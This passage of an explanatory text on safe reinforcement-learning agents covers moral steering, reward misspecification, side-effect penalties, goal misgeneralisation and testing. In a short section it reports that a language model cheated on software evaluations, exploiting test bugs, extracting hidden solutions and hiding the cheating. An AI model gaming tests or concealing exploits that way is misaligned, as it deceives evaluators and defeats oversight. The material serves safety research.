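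MorAL, the method from *Stay Moral and Explore* described earlier, uses a learned moral policy instead of a fixed penalty. The paper reports better task performance and less immoral behaviour than strong earlier methods in various Jiminy Cricket games. The conscience, like the Pac-Man supervisor, evaluates one action at a time, so learning from whole trajectories could help.

### Mixing in a classifier during play

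The MACHIAVELLI benchmark has its own version of the conscience, with separate penalties for immorality, power-seeking and lowering other characters' well-being. It acts during training, so a designer who changes the penalties has to train again, and each game needs its own agent. Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer agents that had already finished training. Their policy mixes two sets of probabilities:

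$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{agent}}$ is computed from the agent's Q-values with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. $P_{\text{classifier}}$ comes from a classifier for one kind of behaviour, such as killing, and is highest for the actions least likely to involve it. The choice of action depends only on $P_{\text{agent}}$ at $\alpha = 0$ and only on $P_{\text{classifier}}$ at $\alpha = 1$.

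In the lamp example, Q-values of 5.0 and 4.2 become probabilities of 69 per cent for stealing and 31 per cent for asking. If the classifier gives stealing 2 per cent and asking 98, an agent that weights the two distributions equally steals about 35 per cent of the time. Mixing makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't rule it out. With the conscience and a penalty of 1, the agent would always ask.

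The table gives averages over ten test games. Each steered agent targets a single attribute, so each row for steered agents also averages over agents with different targets. The third column is the share of the unsteered agent's gain over random play that each agent keeps.

| Agent | Points | Gain kept | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 0% | 100 |
| Unsteered | 29.7 | 100% | 162 |
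| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 89% | 106 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 41% | 106 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 20% | 100 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 6% | 96 |
| Steered during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 0% | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the trained conscience in ethical behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its violation total is slightly lower, but the agent loses most of its skill. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the two methods have the same violation total, and the trained conscience keeps more than twice as much of the gain, so it is the better choice for a designer who has the resources to train again.

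The method looks better when the designer cares about one particular attribute. At $\alpha = 0.5$, agents steered away from deception scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the trained conscience. At $\alpha = 1$, agents steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 102. Each figure comes from an agent with a different target, so a single agent can't achieve all of these reductions. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant across the ten games. The paper gives two different figures for physical harm at $\alpha = 1$ (62 and 91).

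### How much of the effect is steering

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, steering agents towards each kind of violation, which is a useful check on the main result.

| Classifier weight 0.8 | Unsteered | Steered away | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 71 | 159 |
| Killing | 162 | 74 | 144 |
| All violations | 162 | 96 | 110 |
| Points | 29.7 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

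The classifiers control the behaviour they target, since deception is more than twice as high when agents are steered towards it as when they are steered away from it. But total violations fell from 162 to 110 even when agents were steered towards harm, about four-fifths of the fall when they were steered away from it. Unsteered agents killed more than agents steered towards killing.

The most likely explanation is that any interference makes the agent play worse, and a worse player behaves more like the random agent, whose violations are 100 by definition. Points fell by almost the same amount in both directions. Part of the loss may come from turning Q-values into probabilities, because an agent that always picked its best action would now often pick another. A good control would be mixing the agent's probabilities with meaningless ones and measuring how far violations fall.

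Applying the method to agents that already had a conscience supports the same conclusion. At $\alpha = 0.2$, their score fell from 27.7 to 18.3, while total violations fell from 106 to 104.

False alarms can also lower the score, because each one steers the agent away from a harmless action that might have been the best one. Violations are rare, so Mujtaba and colleagues tuned their classifiers to miss as few as possible. The classifier for killing catches 94 per cent of cases, but judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the actions it flags involves killing. They consider false alarms less risky than missed violations, which is reasonable for safety.

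### Trading one harm for another

Steering an agent away from one harm changes others too. Mujtaba and colleagues measured how steering agents by one attribute changed each of the others. Killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, so a designer who targets one of them may reduce the rest without targeting them separately. The main exception is the trade-off between violence and lying described earlier, so a designer who steers an agent away from killing should check whether it has started to lie more.

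The method can target two attributes at once by averaging their classifiers. At $\alpha = 0.5$, targeting pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm brought total violations to about 97, with a score of 14.1 points. Both targets get equal weight, so the method cannot yet weight killing more heavily than lying.

In the reverse runs, steering also undid a trained conscience. With a classifier weight of 0.8, steering conscience agents towards killing raised their killing score from 102 to 163, and steering them towards deception raised their deception score from 98 to 162. These scores are about as bad as those of an agent that never had a conscience, or worse. Mujtaba and colleagues see this reversibility as an advantage, because a designer can correct a conscience trained on the wrong values. But anyone who can change the agent's action probabilities during play can also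 remove good behaviour it learned in training.

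## Testing for reward hacking, side effects and failure on new levels

Reward terms, limits and shields only address problems that someone anticipated, so a steered agent can still misbehave in other ways. Reward hacking, side effects and failure on new levels each show up in different ways.

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the result the designer wanted gets worse. A side effect is a needless change the agent makes to something else in the game while completing its task. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent appears to behave correctly in training but competently pursues the wrong goal on new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to tell this from reward hacking. An agent that hacks its reward scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent with the wrong goal scores poorly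 on its own training reward once the levels change.

A designer fixes reward hacking by changing the reward. If an agent misgeneralises, the reward was already right, so the designer needs to train the agent on different levels instead.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They used simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin treatment, along with Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine faulty training rewards and paired each with a "true" reward that the agent never received. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

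| Simulator | Fault in the training reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the shift abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too lightly | No | No |
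| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the average-speed task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. With a small network, the car merges and slows the traffic slightly. With a large one, it stops on the slip road and never merges. Average speed rises because the many cars already on the motorway don't have to slow down, but the people in the waiting car never get to work. The true reward drops sharply at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks would not have predicted the failure. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions.

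Neither Riverraid reward caused problems as the networks grew. One was for a "pacifist run", in which the plane survives as long and shoots as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some agents survived without shooting by using a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running.

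In the other Riverraid task, the true reward was for staying alive and flying smoothly. Larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training did. It rose along with the training reward at first, then fell.

Two other tests varied what the agent could do or see. When agents in the traffic simulator could control acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell but the training reward stayed about the same. Better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID simulator. A designer who waits for a suspicious rise in training reward could therefore miss a failure.

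Checking that the two rewards usually agree is not enough either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between them over 30 episodes per agent and found it was positive in most cases, including several with reward hacking. Their results show that greater capability can make a faulty reward more harmful, but four of the nine rewards did no harm as networks grew.

Much stronger agents still exploit the programs that score them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the cheating.

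METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11.3 hours under its normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). One model's results on software tasks don't establish a trend, and the lower estimate is right only if METR caught all the cheating. But the gap is so large that any tester should decide how to score exploits before seeing the results.

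### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't write down the true reward may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a smaller agent or an imitation of human players. Pan and colleagues used such a trusted policy to detect reward hacking. They ran an unknown agent and measured how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situations.

They tested the detectors on five groups of 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. A detector based on the average difference ranked a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in one traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the COVID task. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A detector based on the spread of the differences reached 88 per cent in the COVID task but only 57 per cent in another traffic task. A designer who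 did not know the fault in advance could not tell which detector to trust.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the trusted policy during training instead, and also to define reward hacking. In an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises, a training reward is hackable if it ever prefers the worse of two policies. That rules out almost everything except a rescaled copy of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ask only that the training reward $\tilde R$ correlate with the true reward $R$ in the situations that a trusted "base" policy meets. Reward hacking has then occurred if training on $\tilde R$ produces a policy $\pi$ that is worse than the base policy:

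$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the expected return. A training reward usually stops working in situations its designer did not have in mind, so one remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. The Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play had a penalty on differences in their action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the problem, because small differences in actions can add up to a large difference in where the agent goes.

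Suppose the base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and the agent steps right 55 per cent of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the base policy's is only 0.005 per step. But after 1,000 steps, the base policy will usually be within about 32 cells of its starting point, while the agent will be about 100 cells to the right.

The same thing can happen in the insulin simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues used a training reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin, while the true reward was based on the patient's health. An agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Every dose is close to what the base policy would give, but together the small reductions push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

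They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is more sensitive than the Kullback–Leibler divergence to situations the base policy rarely reaches. If the agent reaches a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, the term inside the chi-squared expectation is 99, while the Kullback–Leibler term is about 4.6.

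In theory, the penalty weight should be $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training reward under the base policy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the weight is $0.6\sigma$, and with perfect correlation it is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the agent's penalised return is higher than the base policy's return, its true return is higher too. They also show that nearly all penalties on action probabilities fail to give such a guarantee.

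They tested both kinds of penalty in the three simulators and in a small game from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the game, a robot should water tomatoes, but it also gets training reward for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the chi-squared divergence for both penalties. Higher returns are better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

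| | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Close in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes, but penalizing differences in actions alone did not improve on the base policy in the COVID and insulin tasks. Comparing states as well as actions helped most clearly in the insulin task. Comparing states alone was less reliable, and in the traffic task it gave −2.18, hardly better than the base policy.

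These results probably overstate how well every version of the penalty works. Each figure uses the best penalty weight of those tried, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ doesn't solve this, since a designer without the true reward also has to guess $r$. The occupancy penalty is also harder to use, because it needs another network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the base policy. As in Diplomacy, keeping the agent close to the base policy also discourages good strategies that the base policy never uses.

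Later work tries to rely less on a guessed correlation or a fixed training reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition and adds robust optimisation to prepare for unfavourable cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preference comparisons to correct a faulty reward. Its method performed relatively poorly without two extra terms that restrain the corrections, but removing just one hurt performance only in the COVID and insulin tasks.

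### Side effects in SafeLife

An agent can earn its reward as intended and still damage things the reward does not cover. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game for measuring these side effects. The game uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies.

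The agent walks around the grid, adding or removing living cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each new cell in a blue target area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green cells do not affect its reward, but in many green patterns, disturbing one cell can destroy the whole pattern.

The side-effect score compares the green cells after an episode with those that would be there if the agent had done nothing. To allow for randomness, the software runs both versions of the board for another 1,000 steps and compares the average positions of the cells. A score of zero means no damage. Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because penalising damage to green cells during training would teach the agent about those cells rather than about side effects in general.

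The damage done by PPO agents with no side-effect penalty fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their task. They did not become safer as their skill improved further.

A simple remedy is to penalise the agent for every cell that differs from the start of the level. This reduced the damage on boards that do not change by themselves, though safety was still poor. It worked badly in levels with spawners, which create new cells at random. The penalty also covered changes the agent had not caused, so the agent had a reason to destroy the spawners to prevent them.

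### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a less direct penalty. Breaking something often makes it harder to achieve other goals later, even if those goals have nothing to do with the current task. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue some auxiliary goals:

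$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$.

In an invented example, one auxiliary goal is worth 20 if the agent does nothing, 19.5 if it pushes a crate that it can push back, and 8 if it destroys a pattern that it cannot rebuild. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.05 points for pushing the crate and 1.2 points for destroying the pattern, which is more than the agent earns for removing a red cell. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

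The auxiliary reward came from a network rather than being chosen by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the reward. The software took a million steps to learn the Q-values for this reward, then trained the agent for another 3.9 million while raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of a PPO agent that had no side-effect penalty.

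| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because an agent with a simple penalty for changing the board usually earned no reward there. On two of the other boards, agents with the simple penalty caused less damage than AUP agents but also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP may also act as a shaping reward, which would explain why AUP agents sometimes learned faster than PPO agents.

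The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second experiment on the first task, with the same default settings, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the table. The two experiments used different levels, and separate results for each set suggest that AUP's performance depends on the levels used. Turner and colleagues also trained and tested agents on the same eight levels in the main tests. When they trained agents on more levels, AUP's side effects tended to increase but stayed below PPO's.

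Under this formula, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so a large penalty can make the agent passive. When $\lambda$ rose to 0.5, Turner and colleagues' agents became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley saw the same with their simpler penalty.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that a driving agent whose actions are compared with inaction at each step might judge letting go of the wheel to be the least disruptive choice. Turner and colleagues make passivity less likely by raising $\lambda$ gradually, so that the agent learns its task first. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to adjust $\lambda$ while the agent operates, to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but someone still has to define a bad outcome. In their review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to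 Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that important problems with such penalties remain unsolved.

### The moved coin

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle new levels, which software generates from numbered seeds. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents to collect the coin for 10 points, then moved it to random places.

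The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right and fetching the coin had earned exactly the same reward. The boat race had a similar tie, but here the reward was correct, and moving the coin was enough to make the two behaviors earn different rewards.

An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, and found that their agents collected the coin somewhat more often than that. This is doubtful evidence that the agents had partly learned the right goal. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent beat its baseline by 3.63 per cent, and suggested that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

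Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The same amount of variety may not be enough in another game. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the cheese's position until the region was quite large.

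Two other tests changed how the objects looked or how many there were. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Every target in training had been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not distinguish colour from shape. Another agent earned points for opening chests, which used up one key each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

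It can be hard to tell what an agent has learned to pursue. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of its network that estimates future return gave the highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference, so a designer who relied on those estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

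Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first is higher and the agent earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent heading for the wrong place had a goal, and 7 per cent for one that had got stuck. The calculation is impractical for large games, so designers have to rely on watching the agent.

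### Choosing better training levels

Adding variety works only if training gives enough weight to the rare levels. Suppose 1 per cent of CoinRun's training levels have the coin in the middle, and an agent that always runs right collects it in every level except those. The agent loses only 0.1 points out of 10 on average, so training may stop improving it before it learns to look for the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. The agent above has a regret of 10 on every level with a moved coin. Training to minimise the largest regret therefore concentrates on those levels, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected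 regret.

In the paper's grid games, choosing levels at random led to misgeneralisation, while current methods that choose levels by regret were more robust. These methods did not always find the policy that the theory requires, so the proof does not guarantee their results. The level generator must also be able to produce levels where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a simpler one lead to different behaviour. If it always puts the coin on the right, an agent that simply runs right has no regret on any level.

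*CoinRun* uses a different algorithm, called ACE. The agent keeps learning on levels with a moved coin and no reward information, and the paper reports that the agent generalises to the correct goal. This could help a studio that has new levels but no labels for them.

Designers would need less of this testing if they could predict how an agent's goal will generalise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each on over 250 unfamiliar environments, to try to predict their behaviour from how they were trained. Until such predictions are reliable for a particular game, the designer has to test the agent on changed levels, for example by moving the coin.

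### A test procedure

A designer can check for all three failures with the following steps:

1. **Choose held-out measures.** Keep at least one measure of success and one of damage out of the reward, and decide before training how to count exploits. Average commuting time would have exposed the car that refused to merge.
2. **Train several agents with different seeds.** If 30 per cent of training runs fail, as with the shortest-path potential in SimpleCrossing, a single run has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and five runs have an 83 per cent chance.
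3. **Keep training after the agent looks good.** Save policies along the way and plot the training reward beside the held-out measures. This would have caught the Riverraid agent whose true reward rose at first and then fell.
4. **Test on unseen levels of the same kind.** This catches agents that have memorised their training levels. It would not have caught the CoinRun failure, because new levels from the ordinary generator still have the coin on the right.
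5. **Move the goal.** List everything that always accompanied success in training, such as the coin's position or the target's colour, and change one item at a time. Using the same level with and without the change makes the cause clear. This would have caught the CoinRun, maze and yellow-line failures.
6. **Compare the game world with a run in which the agent does nothing.** This would have revealed the ruined green patterns in SafeLife. Check the task score as well, in case the agent avoids damage only by standing still.
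7. **Watch episodes.** A few seconds of video would have shown the frozen Riverraid plane, the endless Pong rallies and the Horizon agent's habit of removing parts with explosives.

Watching a random sample of episodes finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If an exploit appears in one episode in 100, watching 20 episodes gives only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 300. A more efficient method is to have software pick the episodes with the highest training reward, the worst held-out scores or the greatest length, and to add a few at random for faults that none of these measures detect.

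When a test reveals a fault, the designer will usually change the reward or the training levels and test again. After a few rounds, the agent may do well on the test levels partly because the designer kept making changes until it did well on those levels. The designer should therefore reserve a separate set of levels and changed goal positions for testing the final version, and use it only once.
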